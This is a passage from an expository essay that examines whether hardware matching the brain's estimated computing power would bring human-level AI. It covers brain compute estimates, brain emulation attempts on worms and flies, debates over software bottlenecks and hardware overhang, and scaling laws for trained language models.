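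*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) calculates a much higher range, from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Real neurons fire about once a second or less on average, so the result is an upper limit on what the modelled brain could do and a poor estimate of what a real brain does.

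### Simulating the biology

All the numbers so far concern what the brain accomplishes. Copying how it does so could take far more compute. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimated the requirement at increasing levels of detail:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of 100 million groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
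| Each neuron's pulses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of 10¹⁵ small compartments of neurons | 10²² |
| Concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of about 1,000 proteins and other molecules in each | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Each figure is the number of things to track, times the computation needed for one update, times the updates per second. For compartments, that is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴. In an informal poll at a brain emulation workshop, most respondents expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual pulses and small molecules, a span of seven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith suspects the choice of attendees affected the result.

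Estimates of a brain's computing power vary widely even for a fruit fly. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) puts the fly's brain at 10⁹ FLOP/s if only the network matters, and at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if the electrical workings of neurons matter too. The higher figure comes from multiplying the computation needed to simulate one neuron in detail by the network's total operations. Multiplying by the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons would be more natural, and gives only 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

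More recent work suggests that memory is often a tighter constraint than speed. According to the figures in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s, and simulating a whole mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the simulation needs one to two terabytes. At the same FLOP/s per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

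*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute. The processors ran far below their rated speed because the neurons' pulses are sparse and scattered across memory. The simulation's wiring matched a human brain's only broadly. Nobody has mapped all the connections in a human brain, and the largest piece mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre.

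### Enough, equivalent and minimum

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge. A builder wants to know whether a pile of bricks is enough to build a bridge, and can study only an old one across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, though a cleverer design might use far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, no definite number of bricks is "equivalent" to it.

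Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ estimates how much compute would be enough for a machine with the right software to perform the tasks that a brain can. The hardware argument depends on this number. The emulation table estimates how much compute it takes to reproduce the brain's biology, which bears on the argument only if people get the software by copying a brain. Someone who rejects the argument because simulating every protein would take too much compute is using the wrong row of the table, unless intelligence depends on that detail.

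The minimum computing power that any mind would need is a third quantity, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Moravec's chart is meant to rate humans and animals by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate them, but the retina comparison shows only how much computing power well-written programs of the 1990s used. Engineers don't have to build from slow, unreliable cells on a small energy budget, as evolution did, so the true minimum could be far below 10¹⁵. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, suspected that the brain is probably close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, a machine could save little computing power on those tasks.

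Uncertainty about the minimum favours the hardware argument, since it can only mean that parity comes earlier. These quantities exclude the compute needed to train a system, which is usually far greater than what is needed to run it.

### Brain size and intelligence

Moravec's method scales computing power with brain size, and the hardware argument uses computing power as a rough guide to ability. If both are right, bigger brains should generally be more intelligent.

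How the human brain compares with those of other species depends on what one counts. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human total of 86 billion, but nearly 98% of them are in the cerebellum. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion, against roughly 16 billion in a human's. Comparisons with birds suggest that brain size is also a poor measure. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about a quarter as much as a rhesus monkey's, but its pallium, the part that corresponds to the cortex, holds about 1.9 billion neurons, against 1.7 billion in the monkey's cortex. Parrots and crows do well on many of the problem-solving tests given to monkeys and apes, which fits their neuron counts better than their brain weights.

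By one count, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human figure. The whale may be more intelligent than people can tell, or each of its neurons may compute less. Either way, a simple count puts humans at the top only if the measure is chosen after the fact.

Among people, brain volume is weakly correlated with intelligence. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, covering 88 studies, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores. Volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score three to four points higher. A later study of more than 13,000 people in Britain found a correlation of 0.19.

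People can also lose a great deal of brain tissue and keep much of their ability. Carlsmith cites a study of patients who had one brain hemisphere removed or disconnected to control severe seizures. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients whose scores the researchers compared. Illness had often already damaged that hemisphere, so the other may have taken over its functions before the operation.

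These comparisons cover a narrow range, because healthy adult brains differ at most about twofold in size. Estimates of their computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand. We can infer little from a weak correlation over a twofold range about the effect of a thousandfold increase in hardware, but the weakness of the correlation does make it hard to treat the quantity of hardware as a measure of intelligence in itself.

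### When machines passed the estimates

In 1998, Moravec predicted that the largest supercomputers would have more than enough power for a human mind within about a decade, and that machines costing about $1,000 would have enough in the 2020s. Judged by his own estimate of 10¹⁴, both forecasts were good. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, and a Foresight Institute post on human-equivalent processing power priced a Blue Gene at $30 million. In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, became the first machine to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

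| Estimate of the brain | First supercomputer | First single AI chip | $1,000 worth of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2005 | 2017 | 2024–25 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central judgment) | 2008 | 2022 | about 2030 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2013 | not by 2025 | mid- to late 2030s |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 2018 | not by 2025 | about 2041 |
| 10¹⁸ (emulating each neuron's pulses) | 2022 | not by 2025 | about 2047 |

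The last column is based on the price of AI chips at the end of 2025 and on the assumption that performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year. The columns are not strictly comparable because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips reach their speeds with 16 or 8 bits. Carlsmith thinks this lower precision is enough for synapses. The V100, from 2017, performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the H100, from 2022, about 10¹⁵. Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits, a quarter of Kurzweil's figure.

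By most estimates of the compute needed to match the brain's tasks, anyone who can afford a supercomputer already has enough. Developers who train models on hundreds of thousands of chips long ago passed even the top of Carlsmith's range. Simulating the brain in detail takes far more compute. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together perform about 2 × 10²² operations per second, enough to track the electrical compartments of two human brains if memory and communication were no obstacle.

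Shulman and Sandberg's version of the argument requires hardware that matches the brain's computing power to be *cheap* by about 2040. At current growth in price-performance, each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays that date by nearly six years, so Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans about 23 years. Such hardware would be cheap well before 2040 if the brain estimate is 10¹⁵, but only shortly after 2040 if it is 10¹⁷.

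## Whether brain-sized hardware would yield human-level intelligence

In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks. The US government used it mainly to simulate ageing nuclear weapons. Nobody had a program that would have made it intelligent, and making the machine faster would not have changed that.

The inference from hardware parity to human-level AI is therefore invalid as it stands. Suppose a machine must perform at least 10¹⁵ operations per second to do what a brain does. Slower machines will then fall short, but a machine that fast could still fail if it lacks the right software. Carlsmith's estimate of how much compute would be enough assumes that this software is available. We can't learn from synapse counts whether or when anyone will find it.

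So the argument also needs the premise that the software will follow soon after the hardware. Shulman and Sandberg state this premise openly, allowing two decades for the software once processing power is cheap. Kurzweil, who also grants that hardware is not sufficient, expected the software within a few decades. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's 1999 book in The New York Review of Books, wrote that Kurzweil thought people would by then have found "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence". The dispute is about how hard the software is to develop and whether faster computers make it easier.

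### Software as the bottleneck

Chalmers thinks the history of AI shows that software has been the main obstacle, and concludes that hardware extrapolation is "not a good guide" to when human-level AI will arrive. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Every approach had proved surprisingly difficult, and its pioneers had usually made optimistic predictions that ended in disappointment. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

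*Why early singularities are softer* reports that between 1970 and 2010, hardware capacity grew a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Better hardware brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger ones. Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck, because AI needs new algorithms, which depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must finish before they can plan the next ones. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people could do in ten.

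Kurzweil answers that software improves exponentially too. He cites a calculation by the mathematician Martin Grötschel that a standard production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is good evidence that software has been improving. But people already knew how to solve the planning problem in 1988 and later found faster ways to do it, whereas in 2010 nobody knew even a slow way to produce human-level AI.

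### Early success and extrapolation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, thought that AI optimists kept mistaking a limited early success for the first step on a path that leads to their goal. Following the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, he called this the *first-step fallacy*. Climbing a hill gains height, but it gives no reason to think that further climbing will lead to the sky. There may be a serious problem ahead that the early success did not address. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

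Dreyfus aimed this criticism at people who extrapolated from programs that worked. The hardware argument is weaker than theirs, because a faster chip only provides computing power for a program that might be intelligent, and is not itself even a limited success at intelligence.

However, the fallacy gives no reason to think the goal is out of reach. Dreyfus's argument for that was that human skill comes from bodily involvement in the world, not from following explicit rules, so rule-following programs could not reproduce it. Chalmers replies that this rules out only rule-following AI. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as do neural networks, which engineers can build.

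Dreyfus's more specific doubts have not held up well. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against human players. Bergstrom and West make a recent version of the argument in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from a course on language models, where they criticize people who say that these models "can't do math yet" but will only get better. But by the end of 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The people who expected improvement were right in this case, although past improvement alone did not guarantee more.

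The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related objection on the blog Rationally Speaking in 2009, after hearing Chalmers lecture. He wrote that extrapolation is a bad way to make predictions unless one understands the cause of the trend, and that nobody understands the causes of intelligence. He added that machines already far exceeded the human mind in power and speed but were nowhere near intelligent, so a lack of power and speed could not be the problem.

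Pigliucci chose an odd target, since Chalmers's published argument rejects hardware extrapolation. His first point is sound against the hardware argument itself. Moore's law had a known cause, the shrinking of transistors, but no known mechanism connected transistor counts to intelligence. The second point is weaker. In the discussion under the post, Pigliucci remarked that if computing power were intelligence, Deep Blue would be vastly more intelligent than Kasparov. But Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had only a thirtieth of the computing power of Kasparov's brain. The fastest supercomputers of 2009 did match the middle estimates of the brain's computing power, but nobody was running a program on them that was meant to be a mind. Their failure to be intelligent shows that hardware is not sufficient, but doesn't rule out that it was also in short supply.

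In Searle's best-known objection, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. People still disagree about this, and *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) examines the dispute over whether language models that can pass for human in conversation are thereby intelligent. The singularity hypothesis doesn't depend on settling this, because a machine could design a better machine even if Searle is right. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, since systems that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

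### The complexity brake and the genome

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published a reply to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

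Their main reason was what they called the *complexity brake*. As scientists study a natural system, they find it more complicated than they had supposed, so each further step takes more work. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among its neurons. They also argued that a map of the brain would not be enough to duplicate it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight no one could simulate from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

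Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored Kurzweil's 2005 book, which was written to answer these criticisms. His main argument against the complexity brake is that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, so it compresses to about 50 million, no more than a large computer program. Listing the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, with 37 bits to identify the receiving neuron at each, would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about ten million times as much. The genome therefore can't specify each connection and must instead contain rules that build the same kinds of circuit repeatedly. Kurzweil's example is the cerebellum, where a module made of four types of neuron repeats about ten billion times.

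In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella examined an earlier statement of this argument, Kurzweil's claim that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella replies that no brain exists apart from such interaction, since the visual cortex needs light to develop properly, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need speech. He adds that the brain's modules are not simple copies, because each connects to other regions in its own way and those connections carry information. Researchers understand the circuits in the primary visual cortex best because those circuits are fairly regular, but Novella thinks they are a poor guide to the regions that handle abstract thought.

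A short design can also be very hard to discover. A random fifty-character password is only about fifty bytes long, but nobody can guess it. The genome also needs the chemistry of living cells to turn it into a brain, and biologists have to understand that chemistry before they can read the design. Kurzweil's figure is an upper bound on the size of the innate design, but it is little help in estimating how long the design will take to work out.

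It better supports a different route. If the innate design is small and experience supplies the rest, a fairly short learning program with a lot of data might do what the brain does. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from creating such a program and unlikely to speed up. AI Impacts points out that they didn't measure how fast research was progressing or how far it had to go, so their argument could not show that 2045 was too soon. Novella's example of diminishing returns was speech recognition, where each small gain in accuracy seemed to take far more work than the last. Six years later, a Microsoft system matched professional transcribers on a standard test of telephone conversations. Its engineers had used larger neural networks and more data, without any new theory of how people hear.

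In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo uses the comparison with birds against people who say that AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. They could have said the same about birds and flight. The Wright brothers could not have simulated a sparrow, but they needed only an engine with enough power for its weight and a way to steer. The rest of the bird's complexity turned out to be unnecessary for flight. The analogy doesn't prove that intelligence is like flight in this respect, but it does show that Allen and Greaves's third route could work even if the first two don't.

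### A worm and a fly

Small animals let researchers test what happens when hardware is plentiful and the software has to come from a brain. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, the biologist John White and colleagues published a diagram of the connections between these neurons, after years of tracing them through electron microscope images.

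Compute is no obstacle to emulating the worm's nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives an upper figure of 4 million FLOP/s for a mouse neuron. At that rate, the worm would need about 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, which desktop computers reached around 2000. Even at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, the highest figure Carlsmith discusses, it would need a thirtieth of the computing power of one Nvidia V100. If cheap hardware reliably led to the necessary software within two decades, a complete working emulation of the worm should have existed by about 2020.

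There is still no complete simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which the OpenWorm project has been trying to build since 2011. The most integrated model so far, by Zhao and colleagues (2024), joins a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards food. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that the model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and regards it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the worm.

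The wiring diagram leaves out too much. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts, how each neuron responds or what the chemicals that drift between neurons do. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing molecules outside their synapses.

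*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. The worm models reproduce some behaviours but do not yet meet the standard for emulation. The report attributes this more to a shortage of data than to a shortage of processing power. No method has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The field is also small, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation, so the forty years spent on the worm overstate how hard the problem would be for a well-funded field.

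Models of the fruit fly have recently advanced faster. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain. Its simple neurons add up incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a map of both the brain and the nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept the earlier model's settings and connected the network to a simulated body, without training any part of the system.

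Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, then walked through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls. The table gives the share of sources they reached.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Wiring as measured | 95% |
| Partners shuffled, each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Mushroom body (the fly's centre for odour learning) disabled | 11% |
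| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The comparison with shuffled wiring is the most informative because it shows that much of what the fly needs to navigate is in the specific pattern of connections. Demonstrating this required a good map of the connections and ordinary computers, but no new theory of the fly's brain.

However, the researchers supplied part of the behaviour. A fixed rule, rather than muscle-by-muscle control by the network, turned the activity of its leg neurons into a forward gait, and another rule set the firing of its sensory neurons. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, using criteria set in advance. Seven passed outright, four passed only with some addition or reservation, and four failed. One escape circuit worked only after they added an electrical connection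 that is not in the map. An odour made 68% of the main cells in the mushroom body fire, against 5–10% in a real fly, until they cut the output of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They knew what to correct because other scientists had measured real flies, but nobody has comparable measurements for most of the human brain.

The worm and the fly are strong evidence that brain-sized hardware will not soon let people copy a brain. Kurzweil expected reverse-engineering the brain to provide the software by about 2030, and Allen and Greaves have so far been closer to the truth about that route. But emulating an animal is harder than matching what it can do. For example, engineers can program a robot to follow a scent in a few lines of code without knowing anything about worms.

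### Why cheap hardware might bring the software

In his 1998 paper, Moravec argued that decades of faster computers had produced so little AI because the computers available to individual AI researchers had hardly become more powerful between the 1960s and about 1990. Early researchers worked on expensive mainframes. As computers became cheaper, laboratories bought more and smaller machines, so each program still ran at around a million instructions per second, a hundred-millionth of his estimate for the human brain. If he is right, the billionfold growth in total hardware is weak evidence of how well AI programs use computing power, because most of that growth never reached them.

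Cheap hardware also speeds up the search for software. A researcher who waits a month for each experiment can test about a dozen ideas a year. If the same experiment takes an hour, the researcher can test hundreds, and can use methods that were impractical before. For example, researchers had worked out the main methods for training layered neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the hardware and data needed for large-scale image recognition came later. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger network of this kind on two graphics cards in under a week, using over a million labelled photographs. It cut the error rate in image recognition's main competition from 26% to 15%.

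Chalmers finds a more general reason for confidence in evolution. He argues that it produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. The human brain also proves that intelligence can run on twenty watts. But evolution may have needed enormous luck, as Chalmers acknowledges. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later pointed out that evolution's success on Earth is little evidence about the odds. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we would find that it had evolved here even if it almost never does. It therefore remains uncertain how long people would need to reproduce what the brain does.

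*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the best-known defence of the link between hardware and software. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress later levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning instead. He found this lesson bitter because it made much of the researchers' own insight unnecessary. In chess, for example, massive search beat programs built around human strategy, and Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

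If Sutton is right, hardware and software are partly linked, because more compute directly yields better software. Programmers write the learning procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that encode most of the finished system's knowledge. This link would supply the mechanism that Pigliucci said was missing, and it makes the hardware argument's extra premise far more plausible than it looked in 2010.

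The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the successes still depended on human design. For example, people gave the networks that transformed computer vision a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. Researchers also have to invent general methods before anyone can scale them, and Sutton's examples are all problems on which some method eventually worked. Researchers can use his lesson to choose which kind of method to pursue, but it doesn't guarantee that the current one will reach human level, or do so within twenty years.

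When software comes from training, the compute that matters is the amount needed to train a system. Developers already use far more for that than a brain-sized machine would supply in the same time, so nothing special has to happen when hardware reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 through large training runs on generic learning methods, before anyone had copied or fully understood a brain. Their success supports the belief that more compute helps to produce intelligence, but it doesn't make the date of hardware parity especially important.

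### Hardware that waits for software

If the software objection is right, a singularity may still happen, but later and more abruptly, because hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the software. *Why early singularities are softer* calls the accumulated surplus a *hardware overhang*.

If the software is easy, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford the hardware, perhaps on one of the world's largest computers. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so the intelligence explosion can grow only as fast as they add hardware. If the software arrives ten years after a suitable machine becomes affordable, and performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, the money that would have run one AI will run about 54. After a twenty-year delay, it will run about 2,900. The owners could instead run fewer copies faster or build a larger version.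 Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought a late but smooth singularity was hard to defend.

If software could do a brain's work with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could in principle run about 20 million copies of it. If it needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they could run about 200,000. Memory limits and existing uses of the chips would reduce both figures, and the first human-level software might be much less efficient than a brain.

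Training creates a hardware surplus even without a delay. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if it lasted 100 days. Afterward, the same computers could run nearly 60,000 systems that each use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Shulman and Sandberg's early, gradual case assumed that the first AI would use nearly all the hardware its makers could afford. That is unlikely if training takes so much more computing power than running the trained system.

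In chess, powerful enough hardware existed before the software to exploit it. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that a modern chess program could play at the level of the 1997 Deep Blue on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. This hardware overhang did not produce a sudden jump in playing strength, because chess programs improved a little each year and used the available hardware throughout. An overhang leads to a sharp takeoff only if the software stays poor for a long time and then improves all at once.

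The sudden version of the argument has another weakness. Sandberg attributes the delay in software to a serial bottleneck, in which insights and experiments have to come one after another and extra researchers hardly help. If he is right, the bottleneck will remain when AIs take over the research, and running 2,900 copies at human speed would do little to speed it up. Faster copies would help more, because they would spend less time thinking between experiments, but they would still have to wait for the results.

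## What more computing power buys in trained AI systems

Pigliucci complained in 2009 that nobody understood the causes of intelligence well enough to extrapolate from computing power. The hardware argument then lacked a measured relation between the compute that goes into an AI system and how well the system performs. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has since provided one.

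Researchers have studied this relation most closely in language models. These models read text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers usually measure prediction error by the *loss*, which is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss would be 0 for a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 2.3 for one that always gave it a probability of 0.1.

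### Prediction error falls as a power of compute

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula relating a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that if developers choose a suitable model size for their budget, then

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens. The exponent, 0.050, sets how steeply the loss falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

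The curve has to flatten somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability of the text, and the other two are the error from a finite model and finite training. Chinchilla, the model built to test these results, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a tenfold budget allows both N and D to grow 3.2-fold. The loss then falls to 1.86, a drop of less than 4% of the total but 29% of the part above 1.69.

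The two papers gave different recommendations for using more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. Its developers had divided the compute better between model size and text, which produced a gain that would otherwise have required more hardware.

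The 2022 result has survived re-examination. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the main recommendation, about 20 tokens per parameter, hardly changed whichever sizes they used. The formula is less reliable for forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as the compute gap widens between the models used to fit it and the models it is applied to. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) also points out that there is no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law. The curve is an observed regularity, so extending it by several orders of magnitude means extrapolating without a theory of when it should stop holding.

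### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Predicting text is now only the first stage of training, called *pretraining*. The model then goes through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts problems, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute for this stage rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

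Khatri and colleagues found that the returns follow an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting level, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

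The ceiling, A, depends on the method. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. According to its fitted curve, the old setting would not have reached 0.61 with any amount of compute. Methods that looked better in small runs were sometimes worse in large ones. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours of the longest run predicted the next 50,000 well, but that is only a doubling of compute.

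Predicting how training on one kind of problem affects performance on others is harder still. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Often the trained model solved more problems than the original at the first attempt, but fewer when each had 1,024 attempts. In those cases, reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but less likely to solve some that it had rarely solved before. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

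Developers can also use more compute while a system is answering. *Reasoning models* write out long intermediate working before they reply, which makes them more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. A user can also run many copies at once. Ten thousand copies working on one problem for four days would total about 110 years of machine time. A trained model's ability therefore depends partly on how much compute its user applies to the question.

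### Why lower error is not the same as intelligence

A language model that reached the lowest possible loss would predict what people write, including their mistakes, as accurately as possible. This would take a lot of knowledge and probably a lot of reasoning. But the loss measures how well a model predicts human text, and no point on the loss curve marks where a model becomes as capable as a person, or more capable.

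The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Learning to predict commas slightly better lowers a model's loss more than no longer making a sign error at the crucial step of a proof, even though fixing that error makes the proof correct.

A model's loss, or its error in predicting text, can be only loosely connected to its performance on a particular task. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla and Gopher on 19 text collections, including one of mathematics problems, and Chinchilla had the lower loss on all of them. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored higher in 51, the same in two and lower in four. One of the four was college mathematics, where Chinchilla got 32% and Gopher 37%. That subject has only 100 questions, so the gap may be chance, but nobody could have forecast it from the loss.

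Particular abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and the model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 12% of the tasks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A steady improvement in single steps looks like a jump in the ability to do the whole task. Researchers call abilities that appear abruptly in larger models *emergent*, and some proponents of rapid progress cite them. Thorstad accepts that emergence is real, but replies that the fact that a series of such jumps could in theory lead to superintelligence does not make that outcome likely.

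### Exponential compute and linear gains

Thorstad's main objection on this point is that performance grows much more slowly than compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides the evidence, using decades of records collected from five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation in performance explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
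| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts | error three days ahead falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Predicting protein structures | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate of exploratory wells rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

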